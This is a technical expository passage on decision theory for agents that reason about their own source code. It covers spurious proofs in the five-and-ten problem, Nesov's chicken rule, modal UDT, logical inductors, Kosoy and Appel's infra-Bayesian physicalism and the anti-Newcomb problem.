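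Nesov's post is mainly about what it means to control a program like world2. If we replace each call to A with A's text, the resulting program has no parameters for the agent to set, and its text already determines its output. But the agent does not know that output, and by acting it determines whether sentences like "A() = 1" are true. When A makes that sentence true, it also makes true whatever follows from it. Nesov calls the pair of implications a "moral argument" for action 1, since an agent that has proved them is justified in taking that action.

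Nesov also warns against describing a problem in a way that tells the agent which dependences to consider. If the programmer writes world3(action) and passes in A's output as the parameter, the agent may consider only that route and overlook B. Nesov would rather fill in all the parameters and have the agent rediscover every dependence from the program's text. Such an agent influences any part of the world whose behavior it can deduce from its decision, which he calls ambient control.

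This account works only if the world responds to nothing about A except what it returns. A world that reads A's source code and fines every program that searches for proofs will defeat this agent, and for every other agent there is some world that defeats it. The method also works only for A's own choices. When A considers what a different agent would have got by acting differently, A cannot make the premise true by acting on it, so nothing guarantees that the theorem with the largest u is correct.

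### The five-and-ten problem

The weak point of the 2010 algorithm is L, the limit on its proof search. The right value depends on how long the relevant proofs are, which is not given in the text of the world. A could instead search without a limit until it has one value for each action, but accepting the first value it finds would remove the algorithm's protection, which came from comparing all the values it could find.

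Let the world contain a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and let the actions be "five" and "ten":

```
world():
    return 5 if A() = five, otherwise 10
```

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how an agent can talk itself into taking the $5. He gives A a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever halts. With it A can find out immediately whether PA proves a sentence. For each action, A goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and accepts the first u for which PA proves "A() = a → world() = u". Suppose A tries 5 first for the action five, and 0 first for the action ten. Since this order is part of A's source code, PA can reason about it:

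```
1.  A() = five → world() = 5                       from the text of the world
2.  A accepts 5 for five                           from 1, as A tries 5 first
3.  □(A() = five) → □(A() ≠ ten)                   A returns only one action
4.  □(A() = five) → □(A() = ten → world() = 0)     from 3, false premise
5.  □(A() = five) → A accepts 0 for ten            from 4, as A tries 0 first
6.  □(A() = five) → A() = five                     from 2 and 5, as 5 > 0
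7.  A() = five                                     from 6, by Löb's theorem
```

PA therefore proves that A takes the $5, and so it also proves "A() = ten → world() = 0". A accepts 0 as the value of the $10 bill and takes the $5. None of the proved statements is false. The implication is true because A doesn't take the $10 bill, and A doesn't take it because PA proves the implication. Such an implication is called a spurious counterfactual, and its proof is called a spurious proof.

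Lines 2 and 5 infer from "there is a proof" that "A acts on that proof before it finds a different one". For these steps to work, PA must be able to prove the order in which A searches, so the agent gets into trouble when it can prove too much about its own search. Benson-Tilsen points out that these steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove that A takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

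Slepnev gives Benja Fallenstein the credit for first noticing that spurious proofs endanger UDT. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructs a case with no oracle, in which the quine itself does the damage. His agent receives a proof P from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. P would have to be about what A does when given P, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. This is the reference problem again. Slepnev gets round it with a program Q that produces the proof, and a sentence X that mentions Q:

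```
X:    if A(Q()) = five then world() = 5,
      and if A(Q()) ≠ five then world() is at most 5
Q():  search through all proofs for a proof of X and return it
```

X and Q refer to each other, so Slepnev defines them together by quining. X is the statement that A takes the $5 and could not do better. If X has a proof, Q finds it, and A checks it and takes the $5, which makes both halves of X true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable. Q finds the proof and passes it to A, which takes the $5 because the proof is valid.

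The bad proof searcher in this example was built on purpose, but Slepnev thinks one could also arise by accident. Suppose the world does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that the bill is worth $10 has to include that calculation, so it is longer than the spurious proof, which doesn't need it. If the designer sensibly makes the agent start with the actions that have short proofs, the agent will find the spurious proof first.

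It might seem that the fault lies with proof and that an agent with accurate beliefs would be all right. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post shows otherwise. In the commenter's example, the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent consults a module that assigns probabilities to sentences, and the module is 99% sure of each of these:

```
A() = 1 → world() = 1
A() = 2 → world() = 5
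```

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. So we cannot test such a module by counting the false statements it produces, and the "mathematical intuition" subroutine in Dai's algorithm evidently has to be more than accurate.

### Refusing to be predictable

A spurious value for the $10 bill comes from a proof that A will not take it. Nesov proposed to make such proofs impossible. If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it should take that action at once. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into an agent with an oracle:

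```
A():
    1. if PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a
    2. for each action a, find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → world() = u"
    3. return the action with the largest u
```

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that A() ≠ ten, A would take the $10 and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it does not prove this, and step 1 never triggers. Including the step still makes the rest of the algorithm work. If PA proved two different payoffs for the same action, it would also prove that A does not take that action, which we have just ruled out. The only payoff that A can find for the $10 bill is therefore the one that follows from the text of the world, and A takes the $10. Line 6 of the derivation above fails because if PA proved that A() = five, it would also prove that A() ≠ ten, and A would take the $10.

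By the same argument, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the world program is scrambled, as long as PA can prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original.

Nesov's rule requires a halting oracle, which no real machine has, but there is a finite version for agents without one. If the proofs of genuine values have length at most L, then a proof of an action's genuine value and a similarly long proof of a spurious value combine into a refutation of that action only slightly longer than 2L. The agent therefore only needs to search for refutations up to that length and defy any it finds by taking the refuted action. However, someone must now supply L, which the oracle was meant to make unnecessary.

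The rule is also an odd thing to want. Benson-Tilsen describes it as an agent deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and notes that nobody had shown that an agent free to edit its own code would keep the rule.

He then asked whether a better search order could achieve the same result without it. His agent A, from the $5 and $10 derivation, accepts the first provable payoff on its list for each action. If PA proves that A does not take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, so A accepts whichever comes first on the list. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry of each list. If the $10 list starts with 0 and the $5 list starts with 5, A takes the $5. If the $10 list starts with 7 instead, A takes the $10, since a proof that it won't would lead it to value the $10 bill at $7 and take it. If both lists start with 0, the result depends on how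 A breaks ties.

Benson-Tilsen proves that a designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can be safe only by beginning every list with a number at least as high as any payoff the world could return. If A then proved that it would not take some action, it would give that action the top value and take it. The search order thus implements Nesov's rule.

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested using proof length to tell spurious implications from genuine ones. One idea was to reject "P → Q" if its shortest proof works by refuting P or by proving Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion with a Löbian argument by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

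### Modal UDT and its optimality theorem

Modal UDT is an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions. It returns the first action for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action. Researchers write the agent and the world in provability logic, a small language whose sentences are built from true, false, "and", "not" and the provability operator □.

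This language has a fixed-point theorem that, unlike Kleene's, guarantees a unique solution. If a sentence is defined in terms of itself but refers to itself only inside □, exactly one sentence fits the definition, up to provable equivalence. For example, A() = A() has many solutions, but "A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that A returns 1" has only one, which is given by Löb's theorem. An agent that refers to its own output only through proofs therefore has a well-defined policy in every world that the language can describe. This solves the consistency problem for such agents, although the policy need not be a good one.

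How well modal UDT does depends on the decision problem. A problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents who take the same action in it get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, does as well as any agent could. In the first proof of this, φ states which outcome follows each action, which nearly gives the agent the answer.

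*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens the requirement on φ. If UDT's axioms can prove which action any given rival decision theory takes in the problem and which outcome it gets, then by extensionality UDT can prove that the same action would give UDT the same outcome. UDT's search will stop there unless it has already stopped at something at least as good, so UDT does no worse than the rival. According to a comment on the post, φ need not mention the problem and can consist of the statements that PA is consistent, that PA plus this first statement is consistent, and so on for enough rounds.

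The theorem provides a suitable axiom for each problem, but no single axiom for all of them. For any version of UDT, or any other decision theory, there is a problem that computes what that theory would do, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to every other agent. The problem is extensional because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. A UDT agent with stronger axioms can solve it, but a similar problem can be constructed for that agent.

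It is debatable whether the agent has made a mistake in such a case. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the theorem concerns whether another agent would have done better, whereas UDT evaluates what would happen if the same agent acted differently. Other agents do better in the hostile problem. But if this agent's program had returned something else, the problem would have used that new answer in its comparison, and the agent would still have done worse than some other agent.

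Extensionality matters more than it may seem to. It can fail when the world responds to what someone can prove about the agent, as a predictor who reasons about A's source code would. There is also trouble when the payoff itself turns on a question that PA cannot settle. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has an example:

```
world():
    if A() = 2, return 5
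    if PA is consistent, return 10, otherwise return 0

A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → world() = 10", otherwise return 2
```

Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so action 1 seems to yield 10. Yet PA proves that it would yield 0. Suppose that A() = 1. Then A must have found a PA proof of "A() = 1 → world() = 10". That proof can be verified within PA, so PA also proves that A() = 1. PA therefore proves that the world returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the world returns 0. This short argument can be carried out within PA. If PA is consistent, A therefore never finds the proof it is looking for, so it returns 2 and gets 5.

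Nesov's rule does not help. PA already cannot refute A() = 1, because it cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent and that A returns 1 for that reason. The rule ensures that PA leaves every action open, but PA leaves this one open only in situations where it yields nothing. The post challenges an informal conjecture by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that relates genuine consequences to the length of their proofs. In this example the wrong consequence has a proof of a few lines and the intuitive one has no proof at all. The post argues for trusting the intuition anyway, which seems right, since the agent has passed up 10 because of a possibility that we have no reason to take seriously.

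### Conditioning on one's own choice

Updateless decision theory defines A in terms of the expected utility given that A computes f, without mentioning proofs. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences could try to calculate this expected utility directly. Benson-Tilsen notes that spurious counterfactuals then reappear as the problem of conditioning on an action with probability zero. The natural counterpart of Nesov's rule is to take any such action immediately. But in the probabilistic framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

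A more practical source of probabilities is a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016. It resembles a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and the share's price is treated as the sentence's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Prices therefore tend towards the truth, often well before anyone has a proof, and they reflect patterns that a proof search would miss. An agent that has its complete source code can consult such a market about its own output and get a probability between 0 and 1.

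This avoids dividing by zero, but very small probabilities cause nearly the same trouble. Suppose the market gives the sentence "A takes the $10" a probability of one in a million, and gives "A takes the $10 and the world returns 0" nine in ten million. If A is going to take the $5, both sentences are false, and both probabilities are within a millionth of the truth. But the agent divides the second by the first and concludes that if it takes the $10, it has a 90% chance of getting nothing. If the remaining 10% goes to the correct payoff, the agent expects only $1 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. This is the five-and-ten problem again, but it arises without Löb's theorem. A trader who knows better cannot profit from the mistake, because a bet on what happens if A takes the $10 is void when A doesn't.

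The usual fix is exploration, in which the agent faces many similar decisions and occasionally acts at random, so that no action becomes too improbable and the market has data on what each one leads to. This can do a lot of damage when some actions are disastrous. It also makes it harder for the agent to recognise its copies. When a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed a small random element, Slepnev answered that all copies of the agent would have to share the same randomness, which is unrealistic.

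Newcomb's problem shows how random exploration can mislead an agent. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of A, and A and the copy each have an independent 1% chance of choosing at random between the two options. Otherwise, both take one box. The copy then takes one box with probability 99.5%, whatever A does on this occasion. A therefore expects $995,000 if it takes one box and $996,000 if it takes both, since the random deviation that made it take both had no effect on the copy. Taking both looks better, so A changes its policy, even though exploration has shown it only the effects of its random deviations and not the effects of the policy itself. The copy's policy changes too, and from then on the opaque box is nearly always empty.

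The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory doesn't explain how to compute probabilities under the supposition that a function returns a different output from its actual one. He also questions why they model that supposition as a mathematical falsehood. Proof-based UDT and conditioning can each be read as an attempt to provide the missing calculation. Both give sensible answers in the easy versions of Newcomb's problem, but both can go wrong for actions the agent does not take, which are the only actions that require the supposition.

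Some researchers have since studied how much of the idealised theory a limited reasoner can keep. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that an agent using Dai's original UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming it has a coherent prior and knows every logical truth. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace the second assumption with a single condition on the agent's logical inductor. The condition allows the agent's expectations to fall short, as long as the average shortfall goes to zero as it learns. This average can go to zero even if the agent makes large errors, provided they become rare enough, so an agent that meets the condition could still occasionally fail to take the $10 bill.

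## How does quining work in infra-Bayesian physicalism?

The recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own source code, but someone must still write the routine that takes source code and works out the best policy for it. Kosoy and Appel proposed a basis for such a routine in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Their theory (IBP) has a formula that takes the source code of a program G, a policy π and a prior, and returns the expected loss if G computed π. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

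Kosoy and Appel began from a different problem. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not camera images, so an agent that learns about the world through a camera needs extra rules to translate physics into pixels. Kosoy and Appel call these bridge rules and suspect that they take longer to write down than the laws of physics. Bridge rules also make strange hypotheses plausible. For such an agent, "physics changes whenever all my pixels go black" is hardly more complicated than ordinary physics, so it has to take seriously the idea that covering the camera with a towel will change the laws of physics. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent has no bridge rules. It describes the world from no particular point of view and looks in that description for places where its own program is running.

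To do that, the agent must know its own program. Kosoy and Appel admit that they assume this and note that modal decision theory, which includes modal UDT, assumed it too. Kosoy defended the assumption in a 2022 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (episode 14): "you can always use quining to access your own source code".

### Which programs does the world run?

A hypothesis in IBP is a belief about mathematics and physics together. The mathematical part is a set Γ. Each element of Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one element is correct, and the agent doesn't know which. The physical part is a set Φ of possible states of the world. Each hypothesis can describe these states in its own terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields. The hypothesis, written Θ, links the two by giving the likely states of the world for each element of Γ.

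Suppose G is in a red room and must raise its left or its right hand. If we ignore all other programs, Γ has two elements, "left" and "right". The physical state is whether a lamp is on or off. On one hypothesis, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if G returns "left" and 0.2 if G returns "right". The agent doesn't assign probabilities to left and right. Its belief is a set of probability distributions, including one that gives left probability 1, one that gives right probability 1, and every mixture of the two. It judges a policy by its worst expected loss over the set. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to beliefs of this kind.

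Kosoy and Appel say that a world runs a program to the extent that the world would look different if the program returned something else. The two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.3, since both give "on" a probability of at least 0.2 and "off" at least 0.1. The world therefore runs G on the input "red room" with probability at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove a bound of this kind for any program with two outputs. If the lamp always matched the hand, the agent could be certain that the world runs G. If the lamp were on half the time regardless of the hand, the hypothesis would contain no evidence that G is running.

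The question "will I see a red room?" becomes "does the world run G on the input 'red room'?" A world may also run G on "green room", and then two copies see different things. But IBP does not count how many copies see the same thing. Kosoy told Filan that she doubts anyone could count them, because there is no clear line between two servers running the same program and one server that computes every byte twice to catch errors.

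The general version of this test is the bridge transform, which takes each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x and adds α, the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later exposition of Kosoy's mathematics, explains α with the product 7 × 9. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the world has computed 7 × 9 somewhere, perhaps in a calculator or in seven rows of nine objects. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer.

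Let θ be a distribution over triples (y, α, x). The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of such distributions:

```
θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

1.  θ gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α, and
2.  for every function s from Γ to Γ, the following steps lead to
    a member of Θ:
        replace y with s(y) in each triple,
        delete the triples in which s(y) is not a member of α,
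        drop α from the triples that remain.
```

The second condition means that if the physical world does not determine a program's output, we can rewrite that output without changing the physics, and the hypothesis still allows the result. (Deleting triples can reduce the total probability, so Kosoy and Appel let the members of these sets sum to less than one.) In the lamp example, the rewriting works only for the 0.3 of probability that the two distributions share.

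The agent has a prior over many hypotheses and must transform each one before averaging them. Suppose it gives probability one half to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, the lamp is on exactly when G raises its left hand, and under the second, exactly when G raises its right hand. Under either hypothesis, the agent could tell from the lamp what G did, so the world runs G. If the agent averaged first, the lamp would be on with probability one half whatever G did, and the agent would lose its evidence that it exists.

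### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The construction breaks down for an ordinary Bayesian, who has a single distribution instead of a set. Suppose the agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, and the lamp has nothing to do with G. The transform still rejects the possibility that the world doesn't run G. If the world left G's output open, the second condition would let us rewrite every "right" as "left", making "left" certain, but the hypothesis allows "left" a probability of only one half. The transform therefore accepts only full distributions in which α has a single member, which means that the world runs G. The same happens with every other program. According to Kosoy, on a Bayesian hypothesis more or less all programs are always running, so an agent can't locate itself by asking where its own program runs.

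The evaluation of policies also goes wrong. To evaluate a policy π, Kosoy and Appel keep only the part of the belief in which G does what π prescribes, without scaling the remaining probability back up to one. Suppose raising the left hand costs $10, raising the right costs $100, and the agent is 99% sure that it will raise the left. Then the expected loss is $9.90 for the left hand and only $1 for the right, so the agent raises the right. If the agent were certain that it would raise its left hand, no probability would remain for the right, and the right hand's expected loss would be zero. Kosoy calls this empty case "Nirvana". The set of distributions avoids this problem because it includes one distribution that assigns probability one to "left" and another that assigns probability one to "right". The expected losses are then $10 and $100, so the agent raises its left hand.

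This lets the agent avoid the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. It needs only a prior that assigns no probabilities to its own actions, without Nesov's rule or random exploration. The formula does not guarantee a good prior. It is easy to write a hypothesis in which the world punishes anyone who takes the $10 bill, and an agent that gives it enough weight will take the $5 and never learn whether the hypothesis is true. The prior plays the role that Dai gave to "mathematical intuition", and Kosoy and Appel have not yet specified one. They suggest a prior that favours simple hypotheses and list finding a natural version of it as an open problem.

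### Real histories and fake memories

The input to G is a history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. Updateless decision theory would evaluate π by supposing that G computes π, that is, that G outputs the action π prescribes for every possible history. Kosoy and Appel reject this approach because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that have fake memories.

A prankster could run G on a history in which G pressed a red button and then saw a fire, although G never presses red buttons. The prankster could then do something good or bad depending on G's reply. If the agent assumes that G computes π everywhere, it must account for the prankster when choosing its reply to a fire. It also can't learn much from a real fire, because a prankster might have fabricated any of its memories. Kosoy and Appel say that learning guarantees are impossible in this setting, because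 an agent can't learn without trusting its memory.

Their restricted version requires G to follow π only on real histories. A history is real if the world ran G at every earlier point in it and G took the actions that the history records. The agent treats its copies' behaviour on other histories as part of the outside world. Kosoy told Filan that the agent doesn't "take responsibility" for that behaviour. An agent that goes to sleep and wakes up with its sequence of actions and observations intact still has a real history, because the continuity is logical, not physical. Kosoy and Appel also give the agent a computer for running other programs, and they exclude histories in which the computer returned a wrong answer.

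The restriction does not affect Newcomb's problem. The predictor there runs G on the history the agent actually faces, so the prediction and the choice both follow π.

With the restriction in place, the expected loss of a policy is:

```
Lpol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ)  =  the worst expected value of  L(⌜G⌝, y, α)
                    over the transformed prior, keeping only the cases
                    in which G does what π prescribes on every real history
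```

Here ζ is the prior over hypotheses, L is the loss function, and ⌜G⌝ is the text of G. The loss depends on that text in two ways. First, L may refer to it. An agent that wants Alice to be happy can have a loss function that doesn't mention G, but an agent that wants to be happy itself has to specify whose happiness counts, which it does by naming its program. Second, the text determines which cases to keep, because the agent must look up what G in particular returns in each computational universe. The formula treats π as a free variable and doesn't use the policy that G actually computes.

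Kosoy and Appel call the restriction tentative. They prove that it never depends on what π prescribes for impossible inputs, such as a history in which the agent did something that π forbids. They also prove that for an ordinary agent outside its environment, Lpol agrees with the standard expected loss, provided that the environment doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the environment does depend on this, a selfish agent may suffer losses that occur only in a simulation of it. Learning was the reason for the restriction, but they proved nothing about it. Kosoy told Filan she hopes that when a harmless experiment would reveal which world the agent is in, the agent will do as well as if it had known from the start.

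### Physicalist intelligence

So far G's text and its policy have been separate inputs, although the text of course determines the policy. To score a program, Kosoy and Appel insert the policy G actually computes, written G*, and ask how many other policies would have done at least as well:

```
g(G | ξ; ζ, L)  =  −log Pr[ Lpol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ)  ≤  Lpol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ) ]

where π is a policy drawn at random from the baseline ξ
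```

They call this number the physicalist intelligence of G, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose G may face ten situations with two possible actions in each, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies, and the baseline makes them all equally likely. If G computes the single best policy, only that policy does at least as well, so the probability is 1/1,024 and G scores 10 bits. With the second-best policy, G scores 9 bits. With the worst, every policy does at least as well, so G scores zero.

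The text of G appears on both sides of the inequality, so G is compared with what it would have achieved under another policy, not with other programs. Two programs with the same policy can therefore have different scores. For example, if the loss doesn't depend on what G returns, and nothing in the world does under any hypothesis in the prior, then every policy does equally well and G scores zero, however well its policy would do in a program that somebody was running.

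The definition is just as self-referential as Kosoy's 2013 measure, and again someone who already has the program scores it from outside.

### Why there is no physicalist AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, achieves the highest possible expected reward across all computable environments. Kosoy and Appel explain that it can have no physicalist counterpart with an infinite score. G's own policy always does at least as well as itself, so the probability in the definition is at least the probability that the baseline gives to G*. They recommend a baseline that favours simple policies, and the usual baselines of this kind give every computable policy a positive probability. If the baseline draws G* one time in a million, then G can score at most about 20 bits. An infinite score would require a policy that the baseline never draws, and no program computes such a policy.

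Using an uncomputable agent like AIXI doesn't help here. Such an agent has no source code to look for in the world, so its score is undefined.

Kosoy and Appel then consider a compromise. A non-uniform agent is a program that comes with a table of extra data, and no program need be able to compute the table. One could extend the definition to such agents and ask for the best one:

```
Lpol(⌜G⌝, G*, ζ)  =  the minimum of  Lpol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ)  over all policies π
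```

This is a fixed-point problem, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious solution. The table is part of the agent, so changing an entry also changes which agent the loss refers to. For example, consider an agent that simply looks up its actions in the table, and a world that punishes whichever action is listed in the first entry. If that entry is "left", the best policy for this agent starts with "right", and vice versa, so no table of this sort satisfies the equation.

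An ordinary program that searches for its policy avoids this trap. Its text contains instructions for the search but not the result, so finding the result changes nothing in the text. Let the search be

```
search(x, h)  =  π(h)
where π is the first policy found for which
      Lpol(x, π, ζ)  <  (the lowest loss that any policy can reach for x) + ε
```

where x can be the text of any program, h is a history, and ε is a small margin. If the search is computable, the recursion theorem provides a program G that returns search(⌜G⌝, h) on every history h. G obtains its own text, tries out policies by brute force until one comes within ε of the best for that text, and does what this policy prescribes. It never runs itself, because Lpol needs only the prior and the text.

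Suppose the designer reduces ε from 0.1 to 0.01. The new program has a different text, so it has a different objective. The world may run the old program in places where it doesn't run the new one, and a selfish loss function now refers to the new program's experiences. If the designer had pasted the old text into the new program, it would optimize the old program's objective. With quining, the new program obtains its own text and uses that in the search. Quining also handles other changes to the code, such as a faster search, a different order of policies or an added comment. The recursion theorem holds for every computable search, so the designer never has to update the objective by hand.

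Kosoy and Appel conclude that it should be possible to prove that agents can have arbitrarily high finite scores, but they have not done so. Their published formalism has a finite time horizon, and the argument is for an infinite-horizon version that they had not yet written out. Their list of future work includes a proof that the score has no upper limit.

Such a proof needs more than the quining step. The search guarantees a loss close to the minimum, but the score depends on how rarely the baseline does as well. If half of the baseline policies come within 0.01 of the minimum loss, the search may return one that half of them equal or beat, and G then scores only 1 bit. Reducing ε would help if the objective stayed the same, but changing ε changes the program's text and therefore its objective, and good policies may again be common for the new one. The proof must also show that, for suitable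 priors and loss functions, good policies become rare along the series of programs as ε shrinks. That seems likely for a rich enough prior, but it doesn't follow from the recursion theorem.

The search is also impractically slow. With two actions, two observations and three decisions, there are 21 possible histories and so 2,097,152 policies. A fourth decision raises this to 85 histories and about 4 × 10^25 policies. For every policy, the agent must also work out the worst case over the transformed prior, and Kosoy and Appel leave open how hard the bridge transform is to compute.

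### Must the agent know its own code?

People don't know their own source code, if they have any, which raises the question of whether IBP can apply to them. Kosoy's answer depends on what one wants from the theory.

Someone who wants advice can always use quining. IBP then recommends a procedure that obtains its own text and searches for a good policy, which anyone can follow without knowing how their brain works. Kosoy compares this to running an IBP agent inside oneself, with one's own prior and utility function. Because the procedure uses its own code, it looks for places where the world runs that code, and these may not include a predictor who has studied only the person's brain. Different ways of writing the procedure can also lead to different policies, which Kosoy has suggested may help with cases such as the anti-Newcomb problem.

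Describing an agent does not require quining. Whoever calculates an agent's physicalist intelligence must have its source code, but the agent itself need not have that code or even be able to represent it. For example, a chess program that has never represented any of its own code still has a score. Such a description can't guide the program's choices, but it can be used to evaluate how well an existing program is doing.

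### Later versions of the theory

Under the 2021 bridge transform, an agent can be sure that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't, since a more detailed description of the world might always reveal the program running. Because the agent assumes the worst, it has no reason to want a program not to run, so its loss must never increase when the world runs more programs. For a selfish agent this makes death the worst possible outcome, and in Kosoy and Appel's construction the agent cares only about its best-off copy. Kosoy told Filan that this constraint on the loss was "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory.

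*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lets an agent want a program not to run. It does this with a second, "conservative" transform, in which the world runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires. The change also gives a selfish agent with several copies many more loss functions to choose from. But the new transform lacks a useful property of the old one, under which more information could only narrow the possibilities. For example, if the world has a single physical state and the agent has no idea which of two outputs a program returns, the conservative transform implies that the world certainly doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world does run it, which was previously ruled out.

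The change does not affect the use of quining. The search now needs a version of Lpol that includes the new transform, but the recursion theorem still applies to the search. The post refers readers to the 2021 article for the full description of an agent and calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining hole in IBP.

Kosoy has since sketched what such a theory might require. She divides the agent into three modules. A Simulator runs computational experiments, a Learner decides which experiments to run and writes a program based on the results, and a Controller uses that program to act in the world. The Learner studies only mathematics, because experiments on the physical world may do irreversible damage. Kosoy requires that the Learner's average shortfall, compared with the best policy it could have followed, go to zero as its computing time grows.

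To state this criterion, Kosoy needs the Learner's source code, "obtained by quining", but the code of this one module no longer determines which copies count. A computational universe is compatible with a policy if the three modules, properly connected, would act as they would if the Learner followed that policy. The agent is not responsible for a copy of the Learner that somebody runs without the genuine Simulator, just as it is not responsible for a copy with fake memories, because the Learner has to trust the results of its experiments. The criterion also ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any harm to people whom the Simulator happens to simulate, because an agent that weighed these effects could not experiment freely. Kosoy argues that this is fair because one should judge an agent by its decisions, not its private thoughts. She expects that agents of this type will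 often make the choices that functional decision theory recommends, but she has not yet worked out the exact conditions.

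## Is its own source code the right thing for an agent to identify itself by?

An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent locates itself in the world by finding where its source code is run. Before developing that theory, Kosoy argued against identifying agents this way. Her LessWrong post *Identity and quining in UDT*, published under the name Squark, describes a problem in which an agent loses money because it treats somebody else's copy of its program as itself.

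Updateless decision theory does not strictly need an agent to identify itself by its source code. *A different angle on UDT* writes the theory as a function GlobalUDT(E, A), where E describes the environment and A describes the agent. Quining sets A to the source code of the program that calls the function, but a designer could use any other description that identifies a program.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

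In Kosoy's problem, the predictor fills the boxes by the usual rule but never examines the player. She runs a standard UDT agent instead and asks what it would do in the player's place:

```
anti_newcomb():
    prediction = UDT("two boxes")
    opaque     = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise 0
    action     = A("two boxes")
    return opaque if action is "one", otherwise opaque + 1,000
```

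If the player A is that UDT agent, the program calls the same agent twice, as in Newcomb's problem, so A takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist regards the contents of the boxes as fixed and takes both. The opaque box is full, because the UDT agent takes one box, so the causal decision theorist leaves with $1,001,000. (The post misprints this figure as "$1,000,1000".)

Kosoy adds that a UDT agent would rewrite itself before playing if it could. Suppose that on the input "rewrite?" the agent may name another program to play in its place, and that the predictor runs UDT only on the input "two boxes". UDT then recommends the best policy, which is to answer "one" to "two boxes", so that the predictor fills the opaque box, and to answer "rewrite?" with a program that takes both boxes. This earns $1,001,000.

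Kosoy thinks the problem arises because source code gives the agent too little information about which thing in the world it is. Someone who builds an AI and puts it in a robot knows where the AI is, and has no reason to let it think it might be something else with the same code. She proposes that the agent identify itself by its origin instead. She imagines a program P, the precursor, whose output is the agent's program, the successor. P could stand for a human programmer or an earlier version of the agent. The correct decision theory is then the one that P would do best to install.

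Kosoy calls this theory XDT, whatever it turns out to be, and asks how it would fare if the predictor simulated XDT instead of UDT. The player's payoffs are:

| | XDT takes one box | XDT takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy concludes that XDT takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. The predictor consults XDT no matter what P builds, and in either column the player does better with both boxes. A reader objected that an XDT player's choice determines its column, so it can get a million dollars by taking one box. Kosoy replied that XDT does take both, so every player can choose only between $1,000 and nothing. The reader thought this reply assumed what it was meant to prove.

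This is the old dispute over Newcomb's problem, applied to the player's builder instead of the player. Kosoy's answer follows from her definition of "correct". If XDT took one box, P would do better to build an agent that takes both, so XDT would not be the theory that P should install. Soares objected to the definition because it selects a theory that brings about the worse outcome, and Kosoy answered that P loses nothing by selecting it.

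### Identity by origin, step by step

Kosoy tries several formulas, all of which use expectations under logical uncertainty. In words, with x for the input that A has received, they are:

```
      choose     to maximise the expectation of U given that

(1)   function f     A computes f
(2)   function f     P outputs a program that computes f
(3)   function f     P outputs a lookup table for f
(4)   program π      P outputs π
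(4')  program π      P outputs "wait for time t, then run π"
(5)   action y       P outputs some program that begins
                     "if the input is x, return y"
(6)   action y       P outputs "if the input is x, return y",
                     followed by the program A
```

A applies the winning function or program to x under the first five formulas and returns y under the last two. Formula 1 is standard UDT. Only formulas 1 and 6 mention A, so only they need quining.

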